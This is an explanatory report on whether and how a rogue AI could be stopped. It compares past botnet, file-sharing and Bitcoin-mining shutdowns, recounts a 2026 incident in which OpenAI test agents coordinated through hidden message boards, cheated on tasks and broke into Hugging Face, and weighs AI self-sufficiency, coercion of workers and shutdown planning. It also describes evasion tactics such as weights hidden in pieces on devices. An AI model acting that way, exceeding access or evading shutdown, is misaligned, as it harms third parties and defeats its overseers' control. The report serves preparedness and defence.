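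The last option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Both would have to break into machines that the rogue AI already occupied and might be defending.

Vermeer thinks these programs are relatively more likely to work than the other options, though nobody has built one for this purpose. A hunter's big advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only stolen computers. But strict limits on the hunter's behaviour might cause it to lose to an opponent that has none, and removing those limits might turn it into a second rogue AI. People would also have to get rid of the vermin afterwards.

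Hunting the AI and cutting off the internet also interfere with each other. A hunter program spreads over the same network as its target, so it can't reach the remaining copies of the AI once the connections are down. Vermeer suggests releasing the hunter first and restricting the internet afterwards, which would give the AI time to spread during the hunt. People could instead cut the connections first and then load the hunter by hand onto machines in each isolated region. That would be slower, and every region would need staff with copies of the program before the shutdown began.

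## How past attempts to shut down networked computing ended

Police, companies and governments have often tried to stop other systems that ran on many computers at once. Their results give some idea of what to expect from a worldwide hunt for copies of an AI, which nobody has yet had to attempt.

| Case | How many machines | Who tried to stop it | How long it took | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
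| Conficker, a worm | Several million or more | Microsoft, security companies, domain registries | A few months to block its orders | Nearly a million infections six years later |
| Emotet, a botnet with central servers | Over 1 million | Police in eight countries | Days, after more than two years of investigation | Some operators, who rebuilt it in ten months |
| GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet | 500,000 to 1 million | The FBI and foreign police | Days, after long preparation | Its leader; a new version within six weeks |
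| BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of TV boxes | Over 10 million | Google, security companies, the FBI | Only partly stopped in 2025 | Malware built into the devices |
| Napster, file sharing with a central index | Tens of millions of users | Record companies, through the courts | 19 months | The users' music files |
| BitTorrent, file sharing without one | Over 100 million users | Film and record companies, police | Never stopped | The whole network |
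| Bitcoin mining in China | Nearly half the world's mining power | The Chinese government | About seven weeks | Machines sent abroad; hidden mines |
| OpenAI's agents | About 1,200 agents in contact with each other, 700 of them in the attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two and a half days at Hugging Face; ten more at OpenAI | The weights, which OpenAI locked away |

### Botnets

The Conficker worm, which kept scanning for computers to infect from inside Egypt during the 2011 shutdown, first appeared in November 2008. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, so it spread among computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. Estimates of how many computers were infected at its peak range from a few million to about 15 million.

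Each computer infected by the worm checked a list of 250 web addresses for orders, and the list changed daily. The worm's creators needed to register only one of those addresses to control the infected computers. In early 2009 Microsoft, several security companies and the organisations that manage internet names formed a group to register the addresses first. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day, under the domains of more than 100 countries, and the group persuaded the registries to block those too.

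This mostly worked, but the newest version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. In April 2009 its creators used that route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. They later abandoned the botnet.

But six years later, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology counted nearly a million infected computers still checking for instructions. Several countries had set up centres to help people clean their machines, but these had no visible effect. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP computers. Some internet providers may have thought that a botnet nobody controlled wasn't worth cleaning up.

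People contained Conficker within months but never eradicated it. The remaining infections were tolerable because they do little without direction from the worm's creators. A forgotten copy of a capable AI could keep working on its own, so a similar number of remaining copies would be far more serious.

The Emotet botnet was easier to remove because the computers it infected took their orders from several hundred servers, which police could seize. Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. German police began investigating in 2018, and in January 2021 police in eight countries jointly seized the servers. This let them send commands to the infected computers, and in April they sent an update that removed Emotet.

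Police in Ukraine arrested two people, but others stayed free. Emotet came back in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. By March 2022 Emotet had about 130,000 computers, roughly a tenth of its former size.

Criminals can control infected computers without a central server by having them pass commands to each other. In such a peer-to-peer botnet, each computer knows the addresses of some of the others, so a command given to one can reach the rest. Police then have no command server to seize, though they may still be able to disrupt the botnet. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners broke up GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking passwords, by feeding the infected computers false information about their neighbours. A month later, almost all of them were out of the criminals' control, though more than two-thirds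 still had the malware. The man the FBI named as the leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, was in Russia and remained free. A new version of the malware appeared within six weeks of the takedown.

BADBOX 2.0 is probably the largest botnet, by number of devices, that anyone tried to take down in 2025. It is mostly cheap Android TV boxes, many of which had the malware before their owners bought them. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN, Google and others cut off part of it, when they knew of about a million devices. By July Google put the number at more than 10 million and sued the unknown operators in New York. The higher figure may partly reflect better counting, but it shows how much of a botnet investigators can miss. Most owners don't know the malware is there, and they can't easily remove it if it came with the device.

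In a larger police operation in March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities seized servers and web addresses belonging to four botnets. The four, which included Aisuru and Kimwolf, had together taken over more than 3 million devices. As with Emotet, the seizures took control away from the operators but did not fix the weaknesses that had let them in.

### Napster and BitTorrent

The people whose computers joined these botnets mostly didn't know. File sharing shows what happens when the owners want to take part.

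Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy music directly from each other's computers, but they could only find songs through an index on Napster's own servers. Record companies sued in December 1999, and in March 2001 a court ordered Napster to block their songs. Napster couldn't do this reliably enough and shut down that July. Users kept their music, and many moved to other file-sharing programs.

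In the same month, the programmer Bram Cohen released BitTorrent, which had no single index. Many independent websites list the files, and later versions of the software can find other users without a central server. Swedish police seized the servers of the best-known of these websites, The Pirate Bay, in May 2006, but it was back within three days. A court sentenced four people connected with the site to prison in 2009. Another raid in December 2014 kept it offline for about seven weeks. Throughout, people could keep exchanging files they had already found.

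A network without a central index may still depend on a company. LimeWire's users found songs without a central server, but most used the company's own program. In 2010 an American court ordered the company to disable the program. Someone released a modified version within weeks, but many casual users never looked for it.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers can be shut down as Napster was. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for every customer within a day of the government's order in June 2026 because it controlled the servers. An open-weight model is more like a popular file on BitTorrent. A court can order a website to stop offering the weights, but people who already have them can keep running the model and sharing copies.

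BitTorrent's share of internet traffic eventually shrank, probably because legal streaming became cheap and easy. Old AI models could fall out of use in a similar way, since people have little reason to keep one once a better one is available. But that would not remove copies kept by someone with a particular use for them, or by an AI acting to keep itself running.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

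Bitcoin mining uses far more power than file sharing or botnets, which makes it the closest comparison to moving AI hardware under a ban. Miners earn new bitcoins by running machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles. In 2021 the world's miners drew roughly 10 gigawatts on average, and nearly half of their computing power was in China.

In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and over the next few weeks one province after another ordered its mines to close. By early July the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network had fallen by about half. The government had shut down several gigawatts of computing in about seven weeks, against the wishes of the people profiting from it.

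The network was back at its May level by December, about five months after the low point. Some of the recovery came from new machines, but miners had also shipped many old ones abroad. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the American share of the world's mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%, and Russia's from 7% to 11%. These shares rose partly because the world total had shrunk.

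Kazakhstan didn't have enough power for its new Bitcoin mining industry. When the government shut off the internet during unrest in January 2022, the Bitcoin network quickly lost more than a tenth of its computing power. Later that month the grid operator cut off the miners' electricity as well.

In the Cambridge figures, China's share of global Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September. Nobody could have rebuilt that many mines in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought many Chinese miners had probably never stopped, and had used foreign internet addresses to hide their location until they felt safer.

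The September figure was about 30 billion billion calculations a second. Machines of that period used around 50 joules for a trillion calculations, so the hidden mines would have drawn

3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹² × 50 = 1.5 billion watts

or 1.5 gigawatts. That is more than the computers at New Carlisle, the largest AI site Epoch AI tracks, draw. Earlier, the heat of a gigawatt site seemed to make it almost impossible to hide. The Chinese miners got around this by spreading their machines over many small sites, some with their own supply from small hydroelectric plants.

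Mining in China has continued despite the ban. In October 2025 the country had about 14% of the world's mining computing power, according to the industry index Hashrate Index. The network had grown about sixfold since the ban, so that share was nearly as much computing power as all the world's miners had before it. Some of these mines are probably tolerated rather than hidden, because local governments and power companies with spare electricity can profit from them.

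AI servers could follow the same routes, with some differences. A mining machine works almost alone and needs very little data, so it can run in a shed with a poor connection. Servers answering questions or running agents could also work separately, but those training a large model couldn't. AI chips are also much more expensive than mining machines, and most belong to a few companies that would probably obey an order to shut them down. Miners could also move legally to countries that welcomed them. If every major country had banned mining at once, miners would have had to hide their machines or sell them for scrap, and the network might have taken far longer to recover.

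### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 people had to stop AI agents that were breaking into Hugging Face's computers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its hacking tests and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI's dated account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that the company had several earlier chances to stop the attack.

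In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal software server. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages, and also noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents then used the server so heavily that it crashed on 4 July.

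OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' passwords and rebuilt it, which erased the message board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of these agents had been in training while the first message board existed. If the model learned to leave messages there, the habit would have remained in its weights after the board was erased.

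The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed, and they were looking for something useful on Hugging Face's computers. One got its first confidential data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July. By the next day, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company noticed the break-in when several security alerts, which it sorts with a language model, together pointed to one. The staff closed the hole the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen passwords. Hugging Face later changed its alarms so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

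By then most of the agents had stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of them, including the main coordinators, ended at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. They think some outside process shut these agents down, but they don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which lists the last recorded action at 14:14 that day. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days from the first leak of confidential data.

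The success at Hugging Face was partly luck. If the coordinators had kept running through the weekend, staff would have faced several hundred organised agents on Monday instead of a few stragglers.

The remaining agents did little to resist. According to Wijk and colleagues, one lost access, assumed the service was overloaded and waited. Another told the others that its password no longer worked. The agents were trying to pass a test, and being locked out of Hugging Face was one more obstacle. An AI that expected people to try to stop it would probably have prepared other ways back in.

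OpenAI took much longer to realise that the agents were its own. By the time it did, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

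On 19 July a different alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were now breaking into the company's own research computers, and staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords. That connected the two investigations, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

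OpenAI then needed several rounds to shut everything down:

- In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages.
- By 23 July, they reported that they had stopped all work involving the main model and its close relatives and had locked away the weights.
- On 25 July they stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it.
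- On 29 July they shut down one more version from the same family, which they had missed because it was doing so little.

OpenAI took ten days from the alarm to find the last running version, even though it owned the hardware, knew its own systems and faced no reported resistance to the shutdown. Most of the danger had passed within about a day, when the tests stopped. But the missed version suggests that it would be hard to remove every copy of an AI from computers that belong to strangers. On 19 July, agents running on a different model also found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

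OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the tests, and it believes the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. But its own engineers had chosen where the safeguards applied. Axios reports similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, which have both since said that their models broke into real systems during testing.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation but couldn't have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust operations to become much more plausible within months.

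### How good a guide malware is

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier asks how the break-in at Hugging Face differs from the Morris worm, an experiment by a student, Robert Morris, that escaped in 1988. The worm reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators removed most of it within days.

The Morris worm ran on the computers it infected, so administrators had to clean each one. The OpenAI agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, but the models choosing those commands ran on OpenAI's chips. Once OpenAI stopped its tests, nothing at Hugging Face could continue the attack by itself with anything like the same skill. An AI that directs weak hijacked computers from one data centre has the same weakness as Emotet, because those computers depend on central machines for commands.

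To avoid that, the AI would have to run on the hijacked computers themselves, but its size makes that difficult. Conficker was a file of roughly 100 kilobytes that almost any Windows computer could run. The compressed weights of GLM-5.2 are nearly 4 million times larger and need a server that costs more than most houses. Neither the TV boxes in BADBOX 2.0 nor the routers and cameras in many other botnets could run even a small capable model.

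A botnet of home computers would do better. Suppose that criminals or an AI controlled a million of them, and that 3% had a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, the share guessed at earlier for people who play PC games. That would give

1,000,000 × 0.03 = 30,000 cards

able to run a model of around 30 billion parameters. At a quarter of an H100 each, they would do the work of about 7,500 H100s. This is probably far too generous, because the computers that stay infected for years tend to be old ones that nobody looks after.

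A hijacked graphics card is also easier to notice than Conficker was. At 575 watts, it would use nearly 14 kilowatt-hours a day, or perhaps $70 of electricity a month at American prices, and its fans would run all night. The owner of a gaming computer would also find games unplayable. Some people would still fail to notice, as many have with hidden Bitcoin miners, but an AI running on hijacked cards would keep losing machines.

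In these respects malware makes AI look harder to remove than it is, but in others it makes AI look easier. A worm can't work out why it has lost contact with the people who wrote it and try something else. Defenders against Conficker had weeks between its main versions because people had to write each one. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting, and when one found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others joined the attack within hours. An AI that adapts this quickly could stay ahead of defenders who close one route at a time.

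Defenders can use AI as well. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code, so staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers instead. Anyone planning to stop a rogue AI by turning off AI services would need to keep some running for the people searching for it.

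Malware also has human owners, whom the police can arrest or frighten into giving up. Morris was convicted in 1990 and received probation, community service and a fine. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the same law, but the defendant would be the company that ran the test, not the AI. Prison can't deter an AI agent, which might also continue an operation that no longer makes money. A rogue AI might need people to rent servers or receive payments. The police could arrest these helpers, who might not know whom they were working for.

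Arrests often fail to end a botnet because the people who remain can rebuild it. Emotet's operators lost their servers and nearly all the computers they controlled, but they kept their skills and their contacts with other criminals. An AI could not return if people erased every copy of its weights. But if one copy survived on a disk and someone was willing to run it, the AI could return in far less than the ten months Emotet took.

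## Whether AI could keep power and networks running without people

Botnets, Bitcoin mines and OpenAI's agents all ran on equipment that people powered and repaired. An AI that wiped out humanity might lose its electricity, because no one would be left to do that work. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that an AI that did this would probably doom itself too.

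### Why killing everyone might be suicide

People have to keep repairing the grid that supplies data centres, and AI Impacts estimates that the chips inside them wear out after about five to seven years. Making new chips takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few companies at each step, spread across several countries. Their engineers learn much of what they know on the job from each other, and rival companies have found this unwritten knowledge hard to copy.

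Lee makes a similar point in his debate with Cotra. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work all this out for itself. But an AI that had never run a chip factory would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still take a long time to learn a trade.

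The AI could practise running chip factories and power grids before it attacked. AI Impacts replies that people would notice this more easily than a hidden goal, because it is hard to do in secret. This reply is less convincing, because the practice need not be secret. Chip makers and utilities would pay well for an AI that could run their plants, and Cotra expects companies at every stage of AI production to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it. People would see the AI learning these skills and think of it as a useful product.

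The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to keep power and networks running until it has learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because the AI would need all the relevant people, in many countries, rather than a small group chosen for being easy to persuade.

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that the story of an AI killing everyone to gain power assumes the AI has long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power. But some people kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts thinks an AI might do the same. An AI could also be clever enough to do terrible damage but not realise how much it depended on the people it was killing.

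### A few chips, a solar panel and two robots

A reader commented that the AI Impacts article leaves out how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so omits some obvious partial solutions. The AI could do without a working chip industry when people died, as long as its existing hardware lasted until it could build one.

Without people, AI would also need to supply far less electricity. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, or about 1% of the 3,300 or so that the world uses on average. Stocks of fuel and spare parts that would last weeks at today's demand might therefore last years.

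Some AI safety researchers develop this into a thought experiment. Everyone dies, leaving one AI as clever as a great scientist, which runs on a chip with its own solar panel and controls two simple robots. Each extra chip and panel the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI, and each robot they build from old car parts and motors speeds up the work. Almost every street has computers, and data centres and warehouses hold enormous numbers of chips.

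Sceptics answered that power stations would fail within weeks, leaving the AI without electricity. But one sceptic, after realising that this AI had its own solar panel and didn't use the grid, agreed that it could rebuild an industry, though slowly and with great difficulty. People in this debate assume widely different numbers.

| | The AI dooms itself | The AI can rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The grid fails within days, and generators within about two weeks | Solar panels last 25 to 30 years |
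| Life of an AI chip | Five to seven years | Decades, if the AI keeps it cool and clean |
| Hardware for a human-level AI | A large data centre | Perhaps one gaming card |
| Robots needed at the start | Possibly hundreds of thousands | Two, or a few dozen |

The hardware needed for one AI matters most, because it determines whether solar power is enough. A computer with a large gaming card uses around 0.8 kilowatts. Averaged over day and night, solar panels produce roughly a sixth of their rated power, so this computer would need

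0.8 kilowatts × 6 = 4.8 kilowatts of panels

or about one house roof, as well as batteries for the night. An older eight-chip server with its cooling would need around 75 kilowatts of panels, which would fit on a supermarket. A gigawatt data centre would need 6 gigawatts of them, covering something like 120 square kilometres. So an AI that needed a whole data centre would probably depend on the grid, at least at first, while one that fitted on a single server would not.

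The robots are a more serious difficulty. If a population of two robots doubled every three months, it would reach a million in about five years. But it can grow only if a robot lasts longer than it takes to build another. If each one worked for a week and took a month to build, there would soon be none left. Crude copies might also be less reliable than the robots that made them. If each generation lasted 10% less time than the one before, the seventh generation of copies would last less than half as long as the originals.

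New chips would be harder still. One proposal is to avoid the most complicated machines in today's factories, which print circuits on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. A beam of electrons can draw finer patterns, and machines that use one are much simpler to build. Companies don't use them for mass production because they are extremely slow. Suppose an ultraviolet machine prints 150 wafers an hour and an electron-beam machine takes ten days over one. Then

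150 × 24 × 10 = 36,000

electron-beam machines would be needed to replace one ultraviolet machine. An AI with decades to spare and a large robot workforce might accept that. But it would still need very pure silicon, water and chemicals, each with a supply chain of its own.

### Power stations and cables without staff

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* estimates how long each type of North American power station would run if everyone left suddenly, and how long if a few staff stayed but fuel deliveries stopped. SDStaff Una, a power engineer, wrote it for the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. The estimates are informal, but they are based on months spent in control rooms.

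| Power station | With nobody there | With staff but no new fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days, or six months at low output |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days, until the pipeline loses pressure | Little longer, unless people keep the wells and pipeline working |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

Coal stations stop first because an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average and someone has to push coal onto the conveyor with a bulldozer.

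The grid as a whole would fail sooner than its best power stations. According to the column, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, and the United States and Canada would have almost no power after 24. In August 2003, a few faults spread until more than 265 power stations had shut down, despite operators' efforts to stop them. The operators did separate parts of the grid that still worked. One, in western New York, kept nearly 6,000 megawatts running and later helped to restart the rest.

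The column also dates from a time when coal supplied about half of America's electricity. Coal now supplies less than a fifth, and solar and wind power, which need no fuel, have grown greatly. But most home solar systems are designed to shut off when the grid fails, so someone would have to rewire them, and large solar farms usually need a working grid too.

An AI that controlled the grid's computers could keep power on for longer than if the control rooms were empty. It could respond to alarms, cut off cities that no longer needed power and keep one dam connected to one data centre. A large hydroelectric dam could supply a gigawatt site for as long as its turbines and the power line lasted. A nuclear station might do so for a year or more, but refuelling it takes many specialists. The AI would also have no one to replace a burst pipe or clear a tree from the line.

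Long-distance cables might last longer than the equipment at their ends. Ships' anchors and fishing gear cause most of the roughly 200 faults a year in submarine cables, and both would disappear without people. If a quarter of the faults continued, each of the 600 or so cables would fail about once every 12 years on average. But submarine cables need electricity from the shore to amplify their signals, and routers on land need electricity and cooling. Without repairs, power failures would probably disconnect copies of the AI from each other long before the glass fibres wore out.

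### How long AI chips last

AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years is closer to how long companies expect to use a chip than to how long it can physically last. A chip becomes unprofitable long before it stops working. According to figures in Fortune (2026), an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, mainly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. An AI with no competitors and no way to get newer chips would keep using the old ones.

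In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the common claim that AI chips last at most three years to an anonymous Google employee quoted on social media. Some evidence suggests that they last much longer. Google has said it still runs eight-year-old chips at full use. In February 2026, the head of AWS said the company had never retired a server with the A100, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2020.

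The best long-term records come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting chip failures, analyses 19,319 of Titan's GPUs. For 1,127, the first serious failure was losing contact with the rest of the computer, and for 3,093 it was a memory error the chip couldn't correct. The other 78% had neither failure while in service, though some served less than the full seven years.

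Titan's chips lasted much longer when they were kept cooler. Cold air entered each cabinet at the bottom. Within that bottom section, according to Goedecke, over 90% of the chips in the coolest positions survived six years, compared with a little over 60% in the warmest. This supports the idea that an AI could make its chips last by running them gently. However, Titan's chips are older, and modern ones use more power.

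A less favourable figure comes from the data scientist David Bader, who says in *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. If that rate stayed constant and nobody repaired or replaced any, the share still working after n years would be

0.91ⁿ

or 52% after seven years and 15% after twenty. The world now has AI chips with the computing power of perhaps 40 million H100s, so the equivalent of 6 million would still work after twenty years. Old chips may fail faster than new ones, which would lower this number, but chips kept in storage would probably last longer.

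Whole servers are much less durable than their chips, because a fault in a fan, cable or power supply can stop eight working chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI models running through hardware faults, cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, and many of the faults need repair by the manufacturer. If each failure stopped a server and nobody repaired it, 5 to 30% of servers would still be working after five years.

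Many other faults can be fixed without new parts. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs in an American research computer over 855 days. Servers were available 99.5% of the time on average. Some errors froze a chip until someone restarted its server, which an AI could often do remotely. One memory fault continued for 17 days because no monitoring system had triggered a reset. The whole computer also had eight outages in that time. Networks caused three, file storage two, maintenance two and a tornado one.

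If people disappeared, a shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop an AI in the first few years. It would be more likely to lose power and cooling, or to have broken servers that it couldn't repair even though their chips still worked.

### What robots can repair

Engineers have started to plan data centres in orbit, which would have no people on site. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that robots would have to replace or service about 70 parts a year for each megawatt. A gigawatt would therefore need about 70,000 repairs a year, or 190 a day. If each repair took one robot two hours, 16 robots working day and night could keep up. Space is harsher than a building on Earth, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a site could manage with few robots if they were good enough. The paper lists robots that can rescue other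 robots among the technologies that engineers still have to develop.

Repairs outside the data centre are harder to automate. Machines already do part of the work.

- **Servers.** Technicians can pull out many parts and push in new ones, and the floor is flat and well lit. Robots have moved tapes around data archives for decades. An unusual fault, such as a leaking coolant pipe behind a rack, needs more varied skills.
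- **Fibre.** A small machine called a fusion splicer lines up two glass fibres and welds them together by itself. The technician still has to find the break, reach it and prepare the ends.
- **Power lines.** Drones inspect lines, and crews use remote-controlled arms to handle live wires. After a storm, the crew also has to clear fallen trees, set new poles and drive in replacement equipment.

An AI could replace the person who steers a remote-controlled arm, since that person contributes only skill and attention, but it couldn't so easily replace the rest of the crew. Lee says work such as climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect fibre will need people for a long time. Someone has to be near each job, and the jobs are spread over whole countries.

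The United States employs roughly 200,000 people to install and repair power and telecommunications lines, and it uses about 15% of the world's electricity. If other countries employ as many of these workers per unit of electricity, there are about 1.3 million worldwide. That excludes the people who run power stations, make transformers and mine copper. Cotra's figure of tens of millions is meant to include everyone who sustains today's AI, but it is a guess.

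Cotra says companies make thousands to tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but that these aren't very useful yet. She thinks their main weakness is the software that controls them, which AI progress could fix quickly. Lee places more emphasis on the limits of their bodies. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. Human bodies can also work for decades, and a robot that needed a new elbow motor every week could not replace a technician.

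The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, after ten years they would be making about 10 million a year and would have made about 20 million in total. Nearly all of those would still be working if each robot lasted ten years, but only about 200,000 would be working at any time if each lasted a week. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper on how fast AI could automate industry, predicts that it would take years to produce millions of humanoid robots even after someone had developed a perfect one.

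Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. That requires chips, power stations, mines and the robots to run them. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within twenty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. His middle estimate is fifty years.

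In both forecasts, people are still necessary for now. Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that any major industry would still produce nothing without people, however many machines it had. The first sign of change would be an industry that could produce something without people, even slowly and badly. Cotra thinks AI research is close to that point and may have passed it. She expects chip and power production to take longer because they need physical work in so many places.

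### Needing people without obeying them

Even if Lee is right that AI needs people more than people need AI, that only gives AI a reason to keep people alive. It can still spread to more machines, deceive people or pay them to do what it can't do itself.

The price of a rented server includes most of the maintenance an AI would need to keep running. At $2 an hour per chip, an eight-chip server costs about $140,000 a year, and for that the data centre supplies electricity and cooling, replaces broken parts and repairs the network connection. Tens of millions of people make this possible. AI Impacts is right that recruiting them all for a plot would be extremely difficult, but an AI that only wanted to keep running wouldn't need to persuade any of them, because they already do the work for other customers.

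Cotra makes the stronger claim that AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. Throughout history, human rulers have depended on the work of the people they controlled. Stalin needed millions of farmers, miners and railway workers, and their work helped to keep him in power. Workers can refuse to cooperate, but they have to organise first, and a ruler who controls their food or information can make that very hard.

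An AI's dependence on people would not protect everyone equally. If an AI needed 30 million workers, that would be less than 0.5% of the world's population. The workers would need food, housing and medical care, so the AI would have to keep many more people alive than that, but it might still have no practical use for most of humanity.

An AI could need far fewer people long before it needs none. Cotra describes a stage at which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would still take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands or hundreds, and then an AI might only have to coerce a small group or find enough willing helpers. She wants researchers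 to work out how many people each part of AI production needs and to track the number as it falls.

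## Whether a shutdown could be prepared, ordered in time and afforded

Operators of power stations, networks and data centres can stop an AI only if someone knows which machines it is using and can tell the operators to act. On the third view of infrastructure, power and cables therefore limit an AI only where people have prepared to shut them off. Governments would need a list of the machines, a tested way to stop each one, someone with the authority to give the order, and substitutes for any other services the shutdown would interrupt. A government with all four could act within hours, while one without them might spend the crisis finding out who owned the power lines and cables.

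### What people would have to prepare

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats shutdown as simple in data centres and perhaps infeasible on personal computers. It lists several emergency preparations. Authorities need ways to trace an AI to its hardware, for instance through its internet address. Cloud companies, banks and freelancing websites can check who their customers are, so that an AI can't easily rent servers or pay helpers. Stock markets and power grids need automatic safeguards to keep an AI's mistakes from spreading. For an AI on home computers, the paper only suggests research into options such as shutting down parts of the grid.

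It also grades how ready the technology is. Nothing technical prevents inspecting data centres or tracking chips as manufacturers ship them. Neither chips that report their own location nor systems for monitoring home computers exist yet, even as working prototypes.

A register of new chips would quickly become useful. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a register that began today would cover 62% of it after one year (1 − 1/2.6) and 85% after two. But older chips would remain unregistered, and each year of delay in starting the register would multiply their total capacity by 2.6.

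*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers how to respond once an AI is already out of control. It sorts the possible responses into three classes by how much infrastructure people have to interrupt.

- **Class 0** affects one data centre at most. Staff might isolate one system, or an automatic switch might stop it.
- **Class 1** means shutting down cloud regions, cutting network connections or disabling robots.
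- **Class 2** means shutting down power and factories over wide areas, and accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

He expects that an AI will usually be in either one data centre or a great many, because an AI that has left its first site has probably spread to many others.

Accidents need different treatment from deliberate resistance. If thousands of trading programs react to each other so fast that a market collapses, for example, breaking the link between them ends the collapse. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset easily, like the rules that halt share trading after a steep fall. An AI resisting control could wait for the reset, so in that case officials should increase the pressure in stages and keep each measure in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

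That check could be very difficult. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI hides its weights in pieces on many people's devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the news shows that the shutdown is ending, the program reassembles the pieces and restarts the model.

His main recommendation is resilience, which has two parts. The first is to build controls that no amount of intelligence can get around. For example, robots could stop working unless a computer under human control regularly sent them a cryptographic code, and power stations could have a manual shutdown that no hacker can override. The second is to prepare supplies of food, medicine and backup power so that people can survive the shutdown.

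A little arithmetic shows why the second part matters. If a disaster would cost H, its probability is p, and a shutdown that prevents it costs C, then the shutdown is worthwhile when

p × H > C

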